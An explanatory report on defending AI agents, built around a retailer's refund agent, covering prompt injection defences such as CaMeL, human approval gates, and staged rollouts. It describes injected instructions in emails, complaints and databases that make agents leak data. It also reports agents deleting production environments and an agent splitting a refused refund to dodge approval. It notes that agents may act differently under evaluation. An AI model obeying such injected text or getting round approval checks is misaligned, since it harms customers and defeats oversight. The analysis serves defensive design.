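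Prompt injection is most dangerous when all three properties are present, because an attacker needs a way to get text in, something worth stealing or misusing, and a way to cause an effect. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message containing hidden instructions, collects private messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker. If the assistant can write only to trusted recipients, it can't forward the messages to the attacker.

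The refund agent has all three properties. The retailer could remove A by replacing the free-text complaint with a form of fixed choices, but customers with unusual problems would have no way to explain them. It can't remove B, because nobody can judge a refund request without seeing the order. It could restrict C by letting the agent refund only the original card and write only to the customer's registered address. Then a complaint couldn't make the agent send one customer's details to a stranger. Customers could still commit refund fraud, because the money would go to their own cards.

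Splitting the work into two sessions probably suits the retailer best. The first session reads the complaint, has no tools, and returns one category from a fixed list, such as "damaged" or "late". The second session sees the category and the order, but never the complaint, and decides on the refund. An instruction hidden in the complaint can then do no more than make the first session return the wrong category. If the payment system also caps the refund at the order's price, the worst result is one undeserved refund. The split adds a model call, but the refund doesn't have to wait for a person.

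The rule is easy to apply, but it deals with only one kind of failure. Meta warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The Replit deletion is an example of what it doesn't cover. The published accounts describe no hostile text, so the agent had only B and C, a combination Meta considers acceptable for an internal coding agent. Meta also acknowledges that some useful agents won't fit the rule, such as those that run in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

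### How CaMeL keeps untrusted text from authorising actions

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, describes a system called CaMeL. CaMeL lets an agent have all three of Meta's properties but restricts what untrusted text can influence. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder.

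CaMeL uses two models. The privileged model receives the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the address, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tracks where every value came from. Because the address came from an email that a stranger could have written, the interpreter checks it against a policy before sending anything. If the address is already known and trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user.

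Willison, a software developer, proposed using two separate models in 2023. His version didn't track where values came from, so an attacker could still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address.

In a refund agent built this way, the privileged model would write the plan before any model reads the complaint. The plan might be to look up the order, have the quarantined model classify the complaint, and refund the order's price to the original card if the category qualifies. A customer who writes that a manager has approved ten times the price can't change the refund, because the amount comes from the order record.

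*Control-flow integrity* prevents untrusted text from adding actions to an agent's plan, but the text can still affect which of the planned actions the agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this *branch steering* in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. For example, a customer can still lie to a retailer's agent about goods being damaged. The retailer therefore needs to assume that an attacker may be able to choose any branch of the plan.

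### What the guarantee costs

An agent that must plan before it has seen the data will fail at some tasks it could otherwise complete. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls CaMeL's task performance comparable to that of other agents, which is a fair description of DeepMind's own result, but later tests found drops in performance that ranged from small to severe.

| Test | Normal tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
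|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's own test on AgentDojo | 84% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 on industrial maintenance tasks | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 on the same tasks | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| Average of 15 mostly small models on AgentDojo | 59.4% | 24.9% |

The middle two results come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which tested groups of agents that delegate work to each other. The paper set no policies on where data could go, so its figures measure only the penalty from planning in advance. Across the five models tested, this penalty tended to fall as models improved, but unevenly, as the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 shows.

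If the retailer's agent lost as much as GPT-5.5 did, about 110 more of its 2,000 daily refunds would go to clerks, or about 430 more if it lost as much as Claude Fable 5 did. The actual number would probably be lower, because refunds are more predictable than the test tasks. The retailer could measure it by running both versions on old complaints.

The figures for small models come from *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026). CaMeL also used more than three times as much text per task as an undefended agent, largely because small models often had to try again after writing programs that didn't run. *SecureClaw* (2026) found a similar loss with an adapted version of CaMeL, which completed 29 of 97 normal tasks, while two designs that let the agent choose its next step as it went each completed 59.

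In return, CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in these tests. Xu and colleagues ran 13,935 attacks, of which 2,322 succeeded against undefended agents and 20 against CaMeL. The benefit is harder to see with the strongest models. In a separate test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. The researchers caution that these were standard attacks, and that attackers who adapted their methods have beaten every leading model tested in large trials. A guarantee is therefore most useful to a deployer whose attackers can keep trying, such as a retailer to which anyone can send any number of complaints.

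What writes the rules also matters. Xu and colleagues tested three other defences in which the agent's own model writes the permissions or plans that the software then enforces. Attacks succeeded against each on 11 to 14 of the 15 models. Their own system, CapLite, uses ordinary code to derive the rules from the tools' descriptions. It permits a payment or message only if the user's request states the recipient and the amount, or if the user confirms them. No attack succeeded against CapLite, and it completed 28.1% of normal tasks, slightly more than CaMeL, while using less than a fifth as much text.

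Applied strictly, CapLite's rule would send every refund to a clerk, because a customer's complaint is not a trusted request and the right amount is in the order record. The retailer could avoid this by having ordinary software look up the order first and add the price and the original card to the request. The agent would then decide only whether to issue the refund.

CaMeL works less well outside settings with a few clearly defined tools. Foerster and colleagues adapted it for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. These agents' plans needed about 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 on AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. *INFUSE* (2026) found no clear reduction in successful attacks when a control based on CaMeL's principle was applied to agents that type commands into a computer, though its results apply only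 to that adaptation.

The guarantee can also fail when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. They planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent included the summary in its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, after which no attack succeeded. The fix reduced task completion by about 3 percentage points on average, on top of the reduction from CaMeL itself.

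The retailer would face the same problem if its photo-inspection agent reported to the refund agent in free text, since a customer could photograph a written instruction and the inspection agent could pass it on. A report with fixed fields, such as "damaged: yes or no", would prevent this. Better arrangements probably have limits, however. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that changing how agents are connected could recover only part of the usefulness lost to such controls.

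For the refund agent, the two-session design offers much of CaMeL's protection with far less engineering, because every refund follows nearly the same plan. CaMeL makes more sense for an agent that handles varied requests, has to read text from strangers and can do serious damage. Whoever deploys CaMeL also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, says he still finds this kind of work difficult.

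### Whether strict defaults drive people to unapproved agents

OpenAI's warning that awkward controls push people towards less governed tools applies to strict defaults too. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, 52% of employees admitted using AI tools without approval, often through personal accounts, while 90% of executives were confident that they could see which AI tools their organisation used. Okta sells software for managing identities and access, so it benefits from concern about unapproved use. The 52% figure also covers all AI tools, including chatbots that can't take actions, so the share using unapproved agents is probably lower.

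The survey result doesn't establish that strict settings cause employees to use personal accounts. They may do so because the approved tool is worse, because they don't know the rules, or because no approved tool exists. The AWS interviews provide more evidence about causes, and suggest delay is one. When approval takes longer than the work itself, as Markovic reports, some teams stop asking, and AWS describes policy in that situation as "pushing it underground".

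That is a good reason to remove the wait, but not to loosen the defaults. If a platform automatically supplies a separate identity, a short-lived credential and an isolated machine, nobody has to wait for them. Employees will certainly notice a month in a queue, but probably not a credential that expires after five minutes.

Some defaults will block legitimate work, and how an organisation handles those cases probably decides whether people keep using the approved agent. OpenAI recommends telling operators which limit stopped a task and what evidence would justify an exception. It also prefers temporary exceptions to permanent increases in access. For example, a team that needs to refund closed card accounts during a product recall could get that function for two weeks, with a lower cap, before access ends automatically.

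The register of approved agents provides some protection against unapproved ones. If the payment system refuses any agent that isn't registered, an employee's unapproved agent can't make refunds under its own identity. It may still be able to work through the employee's login, and the register can't stop anyone from pasting customer records into a personal account. To prevent that, the retailer depends on offering an approved agent that is good enough to use. It should track how many exceptions its teams request and how long they wait for an answer, because a growing queue is an early warning that people will start using unapproved agents.

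## Human approval: what it catches and what it costs

If the retailer caps automatic refunds at $100, someone has to decide on the 100 or so larger refunds each day. An *approval gate* is a point where an agent must wait for a person or an independent check to permit an action.

Besides approval gates, organisations often count monitoring and after-the-fact review as human oversight. At a gate, a clerk approves a $300 refund before the money leaves. With monitoring, the clerk watches payments on a screen and can stop the agent, but some bad payments will already have gone out. With review, an auditor reads a sample of last week's refunds and may spot a pattern, but the retailer then has to recover the money.

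Human approval is the only control that can prevent the first bad payment. It is also the only one that makes honest customers wait, and whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how many bad requests the approver stops.

### What the case for a gate assumes

The argument for an approval gate assumes that the approver sees each risky request before it takes effect, understands what it would do, has time to consider it and is willing to refuse. If all four assumptions are true, a bad action goes ahead only when both the agent and the approver make a mistake. If one is false, the gate may add delay but very little protection.

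People often don't see approval requests at all. Anthropic's coding agent originally asked for approval before every file change and command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. By June 2026, about half of its command-line users had written a rule that let some commands through without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of the incidents, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking.

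A refusal may not stop an agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another route after a person denies a request. If a clerk refuses a $300 refund, the refund agent might pay three refunds of $100, each too small to need approval. The payment system can prevent this by applying the approval threshold to the total refunded on an order.

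Requests can be hard to understand because prompts tend to show a command and leave out its effect. In one example from the file study, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Sometimes the necessary information isn't in the request at all, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) warns. A clerk may see nothing wrong with a $120 refund for a damaged lamp, unless the screen also shows that the same customer has reported nine damaged lamps this month.

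*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second can have the worse outcome despite providing more oversight, because every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Suppose 4 of the retailer's 2,000 daily refunds are wrong, and 2 of those are above $100. If clerks check only the 100 refunds above $100 and catch half of the wrong ones, they stop one wrong refund a day. If they check all 2,000 and fatigue reduces their catch rate to 5%, they stop one every five days.

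Finally, people may approve a request they have doubts about. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Knowing the risks doesn't seem to help much. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The share was 70% among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents and 43% among those who hadn't, and heavier use of agents did not explain the gap. Developers who reviewed code carefully were only slightly less likely to do this than other developers (61% against 67%). The figures are self-reported, and the sample wasn't designed to be representative, but they give little support to the idea that risk training would fix the problem.

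### Anthropic's test of human approvers

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Auto mode is also an approval gate, but a second AI model checks the agent's actions instead of the user.

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. A careful person would do the same if 97 requests in 100 were harmless, so the rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic points out that the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

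Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to do coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way. Testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier, the model that decides whether to block an action, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

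Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full results:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and testers caught only 6 of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might do better if they saw only the few requests that a classifier flagged as doubtful, but the experiment didn't test this.

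Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned how many prompts each tester saw before a dangerous command. If it didn't, part of the drop could be because hurried testers got through more prompts.

The 13.6% probably understates what a conscientious employee would catch. The testers weren't protecting their own code, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and a real approver would have to catch many times more of them to match the classifier.

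A smaller experiment found people much more willing to refuse. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. In a second group, a model let 8 harmless actions through and people decided on the other 10, blocking 53.9% of the seven.

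Several things may explain the difference from Anthropic's result. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved, and each person saw at most 18 of them. Some of the approvals may also have been sensible. Almost everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but which carried little risk. But about a third of those who approved every action let it read private messages, so fewer prompts and clearer wording don't guarantee that people will refuse.

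### What an 11% miss rate means at scale

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the classifier that received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It didn't receive the agent's explanations, so they couldn't lead it to a bad decision. A quick first check flagged anything suspicious, and a slower second check reviewed whatever was flagged. If the classifier blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent had to stop and ask a person.

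That version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Such cases are harder to judge than the clearly dangerous commands in the August experiment, so 11% may be too low for everyday mistakes.

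Suppose a company's coding agents take a million actions a day, and one in 10,000 is dangerous. A classifier that misses 11% of the dangerous actions would let through 11 a day, or about 4,000 a year. People who approve requests as Anthropic's testers did would let through about 86 a day. The classifier would also block 0.4% of harmless actions, or about 4,000 a day, though most of these blocks would cause little disruption because the agent can try another way.

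Attackers can try repeatedly, which raises their chance of getting past the classifier. If each attempt has an independent 11% chance of success, an attacker has a 69% chance of getting through at least once in 10 attempts and a 90% chance in 20. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. The refund agent therefore still needs its cap, rate limit and budget, whether a clerk or a classifier approves its payments.

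Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions manually, and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm, but it comes from people working on their own projects.

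### Whether automatic approval speeds up work

Anthropic says that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, or proposed sets of code changes). Anthropic doesn't say how it arrived at the figure, whom it compared or over what period.

The groups were probably not comparable. Businesses had to opt in to auto mode at the time, and the people who chose it were probably experienced users, who approved fewer steps by hand in Anthropic's earlier study. They may well have produced more code changes without it. If Anthropic compared the same people before and after they switched, this objection would not apply, but better models and growing experience could still explain some of the rise.

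A pull request is also a poor unit of output, because a developer can split the same work into two pull requests. The internal memo that Terkowitz (2026) published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* calls counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" measures because they are disconnected from what matters, but adds that they have so far correlated well with the results Amazon cares about.

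Some gain from automatic approval is plausible, since an agent that doesn't wait for answers can keep working while its user is at lunch. To measure it, a company could switch randomly chosen teams to automatic approval, then compare how many features they and the other teams finish and how many faults reach customers. Until someone does this, the 25% figure is not a sound estimate of the loss from manual approval.

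### Amazon's outages

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services went down after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to it. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees also told the newspaper about a second outage involving another Amazon tool.

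Amazon rejected this account. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about the disruption and called the report of a second AWS outage entirely false.

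By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, according to a company statement in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. Hart (2026) adds in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* that changes by Kiro normally need two people's sign-off, but that in this case Kiro had its operator's permissions. If an agent's permissions let it act without the second sign-off, the second person never sees the request, although Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have caused the same outage. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that it still considered a second person useful.

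The outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026 were far more serious. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents in one week, including one in which shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours. A briefing note quoted in the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting.

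According to Fortune's report on the meeting, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, told staff by email that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon said it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It also said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

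Other reports describe a broader slowdown. In a document quoted by The HR Digest, Treadwell announced temporary practices that would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shopping site while Amazon built more durable safeguards, some based on fixed rules and others on agents. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. If these rules applied whether or not AI had helped with a change, the reports of extra review and Amazon's denial of a special rule for AI could both be accurate.

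It remains unclear how much AI contributed to the outages, but the reported weaknesses in approval are more informative for a deployer. According to the extract in Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, Amazon traced some failures to two-person authorisation that was missing or bypassed. In the wiki incident, by contrast, the AI tool only gave advice and a person made the change, so requiring approval for the tool's own actions would not have prevented it.

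In June, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued against relying on human approvers. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes him as saying that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them with hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. Brandwine prefers narrow permissions, automated limits and logs that connect each agent's actions to a responsible person. Hembree notes that Amazon sells the services companies use to run agents, so it gains if customers drop manual approval.

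Brandwine's view doesn't necessarily contradict the extra reviews in March. The reviews covered releases to 335 critical systems for 90 days, while he was describing people who approve one small action after another.

### What approval costs the retailer

If a clerk needs 3 minutes to check a refund, checking the 100 refunds a day above $100 takes 5 staff hours. Checking all 2,000 daily refunds would take 100 hours, a full day's work for 12 or 13 clerks.

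Having clerks approve everything costs the retailer $2,500 a day, at an assumed $25 an hour. Ordinary errors cost it only $160 a day, so even clerks who caught every error would cost more than 15 times what they saved.

Approving only the large refunds costs $125 a day. If one in 500 is wrong and the average large refund is $200, clerks who caught every ordinary error would save about $40 a day. Protection against a sudden loss has to justify the other $85. The $100 cap keeps the worst case at $5,000 instead of the $25,000 possible with a $500 cap. Spending $85 a day to avoid a $20,000 loss is worthwhile only if that loss would otherwise happen at least about once every eight months. If clerks catch only half of the bad requests, the loss would have to happen more than twice as often.

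A retailer that has never seen such an attack might reasonably set the threshold at $200 or $300. A higher threshold makes fewer customers wait but raises the worst-case loss, from $10,000 at $200 to $15,000 at $300. The retailer can see how many customers would wait by counting the refunds above each threshold in its own records.

Human approval also makes customers wait. At peak, the agent handles 6 refunds a minute, so about 18 an hour are above $100. One clerk can check 20 an hour, which leaves almost no time for difficult cases or a break. When the retailer opens in the second country and the peak doubles, a single clerk will fall behind. Unless someone works nights, a customer who asks for a $150 refund at 11 p.m. will wait until morning, even though the check takes 3 minutes.

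A growing queue pressures clerks to spend less time on each request. In Yan's study, people who approved every action took about 8 seconds per decision. At that speed, a clerk could clear the day's 100 large refunds in under 15 minutes, but would probably have stopped checking them.

### Which actions merit a gate, and what the approver should see

Human approval makes sense for actions that could do serious harm and are hard to reverse, as long as they are rare and a person can tell a good request from a bad one. Even then, the retailer should first check whether software could enforce the same rule, as the payment system does with the order's price. A clerk is more useful when a customer has closed the original card account and wants the money sent elsewhere, because the clerk can judge whether the customer's explanation is believable.

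Changes to live systems also warrant human approval. Anthropic has made auto mode the default but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

Approving a plan can be better than approving each step. During a product recall, a manager could approve refunds for 400 named orders, up to a fixed total, instead of approving 400 requests. The payment system must then enforce the list and the total, since approving a plan doesn't make an agent follow it.

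Someone has to decide in advance which actions need human approval, and people tend to put that decision off. A third group in Yan's study wrote standing rules for the assistant and chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant did ask, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond its tasks. Managers who can't agree on what an agent may do will be tempted to send every difficult case to a clerk, who then has 3 minutes to decide.

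The clerk's screen should state plainly how much money would go to whom, and for which order. It should also explain why the request needs approval, list the customer's earlier refunds, and separate facts in the order record from claims in the complaint. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action can be undone, which would help a clerk decide where to spend more time. Giving clerks something concrete to inspect may also help, since Wu and colleagues found that developers who examined line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to wave through several of the riskiest types of action.

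The clerk should probably not see the agent's argument for the refund first. Anthropic's classifier performed worse on cases of overstepping when it could read the agent's explanations and tool results. The agent's argument could sway a clerk in the same way, especially if it repeats a false claim from the complaint.

The payment system should accept each approval only for the exact card and amount that the clerk saw, and only for a short time. Otherwise the agent could get approval for one payment and make another.

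The retailer can test whether approval works by adapting Anthropic's experiment. Every week, it could add a few fake bad requests to the queue, with payment disabled, and count how many the clerks refuse. If they refuse most of them, the 5 hours a day may be worth paying for. If they refuse only one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the retailer should send the clerks fewer requests and include better information with each, or lower the maximum the agent can pay even with approval.

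## Releasing agents in stages, and what the evidence says about speed

Clerks will miss some bad refunds, so the retailer needs other evidence that its agent is safe before the agent handles all 2,000 refunds a day. In a *staged rollout*, an organisation releases a change to a small share of users or traffic first, then widens the release as evidence comes in. The retailer might send 1% of complaints to a new version of the agent, then 5%, then 25%, then all of them, while the old version or the clerks handle the rest.

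Engineers call the first small group a *canary*, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. They often add *automatic rollback*, in which software restores the previous version as soon as a measurement such as the error rate exceeds a set limit.

Suppose a new version gets one refund in ten wrong. At 1% of traffic, it handles 20 refunds on its first day, gets about two wrong and costs the retailer about $80. At full traffic, it would get 200 wrong and cost $8,000.

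Small faults take much longer to show. The agent already gets one refund in 500 wrong. If a new version doubles that rate and handles 20 refunds a day, it will make an error about every 12 days instead of every 25, and nobody could tell the difference for months. A staged rollout therefore protects mainly against large failures that appear quickly.

### The CrowdStrike update, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024, it released a faulty update without staging it. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that about 8.5 million devices crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines.

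The update was a small file of rules for recognising attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that these rules could refer to 21 pieces of information, while the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so the software tried to read an item that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

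CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule, and several earlier updates that used it had caused no trouble. But the tests and the earlier updates all accepted any value for the 21st item, so none used the part that failed. The tool that checked the new rules missed the fault because it was also built on the assumption that the software would supply 21 items.

CrowdStrike now releases every update of this kind in stages, first to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, with a wait after each step to collect data. Customers can also choose when and where to install the updates. In July, a short wait would probably have been enough to reveal the fault, because a computer crashed the next time Windows sent the software a routine type of notification. If CrowdStrike had stopped after 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed.

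CrowdStrike's rollback protected computers that hadn't yet received the update, but it didn't repair those that had crashed. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage* describes a slow, manual repair in which IT staff had to go to the machines. It took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to be online again.

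A rollback has to work even when the change has broken the system that the rollback runs on. The switch that restores the refund agent's old version should therefore be outside the agent's control. Restoring the old version won't recover money that the new one has already paid out.

Releasing security updates in stages delays them by an hour or two for some customers, which is a minor drawback compared with ten days of repairs. There is still a reasonable argument for sending them to everyone at once, because CrowdStrike uses them to respond quickly to new attacks and customers in the last group stay exposed while they wait.

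CrowdStrike also classed the file as configuration data rather than code. The equivalent changes to an agent are a reworded instruction, a new tool description or a different model. These don't look much like software releases, and an employee can make some of them in a minute. But one changed sentence can affect every refund, so the retailer should release all such changes in stages.

### Error budgets

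Even with staged releases, the retailer still has to decide how much failure to tolerate before it stops releasing changes. An *error budget* is an agreed limit on failure over a set period. A team that uses up its budget stops new releases until reliability recovers.

Operators of online services usually set the budget as an amount of downtime. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so if they promise that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for 43.2 minutes that month. If they promise 99.99%, it can be down for just over 4 minutes.

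The retailer could count wrong refunds instead. If it tolerates 0.25% of 60,000 refunds a month, the budget is 150 wrong refunds, or about $6,000. Ordinary errors use up 120, leaving 30 for errors caused by changes. A version that gets one refund in ten wrong would use up those 30 after about 300 refunds. That takes three days at 5% of traffic but less than four hours at full traffic.

The budget is a number that people who want to release faster and people who want to slow down can agree on in advance. While some of it remains, the team can release without special permission.

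The count is reliable only if the retailer can find the errors. Few customers will report that the agent paid them too much, so staff need to check a random sample of payments. The budget suits only errors that the retailer can accept in small numbers. If the agent sends a customer's address to a stranger even once, the rollout should stop.

Finished changes pile up during a freeze, and if the team then releases them all together, it will struggle to tell which one caused a problem. The team should release them one at a time, and it should release security fixes even during a freeze.

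### Widening what the agent may do

A staged rollout controls how many customers an agent affects, while *graduated autonomy* controls what the agent may do for each of them. The organisation expands the agent's powers one step at a time, using evidence from the previous step, much as aviation regulators extend an airline's permissions based on its record.

| Stage | What the refund agent may do | Evidence for moving on |
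|---|---|---|
| Read only | Read complaints and orders, and record a decision that nobody acts on | The agent's decisions match those that clerks make separately |
| Propose | Prepare a refund for a clerk to approve | Clerks seldom need to correct it, and they catch fake bad requests |
| Act within caps | Pay up to $100, within the rate limit and daily budget | Staff find no serious error in 3,000 refunds, and the automatic stop works when they test it |
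| Act more widely | Pay up to $300, or serve the second country | Each new power needs its own test |

The read-only stage can cover every complaint from the first day, because the agent can't pay anyone. Real complaints also give the agent fewer signs that it is being tested than invented ones would, which matters because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. But fraudsters gain nothing by fooling an agent that can't pay, so this stage reveals little about attacks.

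In the propose stage, a high approval rate is weak evidence, since most of the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. Clerks should decide some cases before seeing the agent's proposal. If they agree with the agent much more often when they see its proposal first, they are probably following it rather than checking it.

Evidence about small refunds doesn't transfer to large ones, which attract different customers and more determined fraud. Only about 100 of the retailer's refunds each day exceed $100, so it would need 30 days at full traffic to collect 3,000 of them. It can raise the cap for part of that group first, but it can't get the evidence any sooner.

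If an agent makes a serious error at one stage, it should return to the previous stage, with fewer powers, until someone has found the cause. The six agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, so an agent's powers should stay limited even at the final stage.

### How many clean refunds are enough

The figure of 3,000 comes from a standard calculation. Suppose each refund has the same chance, *p*, of a serious error, and one refund doesn't affect another. The chance of seeing no serious error in *n* refunds is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*. The answer is very close to a simple rule:

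**95% upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean trials**

With 3,000 clean refunds, the bound is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, the retailer would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no serious error.

The time this takes depends on how much traffic the agent handles.

| Share of traffic | Refunds a day | Days to reach 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 30 |
| 25% | 500 | 6 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 1.5 |

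A bound of 0.1% still allows two serious errors a day at full traffic. To show a rate below one in 100,000, the retailer would need 300,000 refunds without a serious error, which would take 150 days at full traffic and more than eight years at 5%. No practical trial can rule out a rare disaster, so the cap, the rate limit and the budget have to limit the damage.

If one serious error turns up during the trial, the retailer needs about 4,700 refunds instead of 3,000 to reach the same bound. It also needs to find the cause, since an error with a known and fixable cause is different from one nobody can explain.

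A refund counts as clean only if someone has checked it. At 3 minutes each, checking 3,000 refunds takes 150 staff hours and costs $3,750. If the checkers notice only half of the serious errors, the bound on the error rate doubles to 0.2%. Some errors also take weeks to surface, for instance when a customer disputes a refund that never arrived, so 3,000 refunds processed in a day and a half at full traffic may contain errors that have not yet appeared.

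A slow release is expensive too. While the agent handles 5% of refunds, clerks handle the other 95%. If each refund takes a clerk 3 minutes, that work costs $2,375 a day, or about $71,000 over 30 days. The retailer would spend this mainly to avoid a $5,000 loss, the most the agent can lose under the tighter limits before the automatic stop takes effect.

A faster schedule makes more sense if the limits work. The agent could handle 5% of refunds on the first day, 25% on the second, and all of them from the third. It would pass 3,000 refunds on the fourth day, and the clerks' time would cost about $4,250. The slow schedule suits an agent whose worst mistake has no financial cap, such as one that can delete or disclose records.

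### What a clean record leaves out

A clean record is weak evidence that the agent can resist attacks, because its error rate on complaints written to fool it could still be close to 100%. The retailer has to test these complaints separately, by paying people to attack the agent before strangers do.

Failures can also be related. If a supplier ships a batch of faulty lamps, 300 customers may send nearly the same complaint, and the agent will probably treat them all alike, so those 300 refunds are closer to one trial than to 300. A record from a quiet month also contains few of the cases that arrive after a big sale. Similarly, running more updates like CrowdStrike's earlier ones would not have tested the 21st item.

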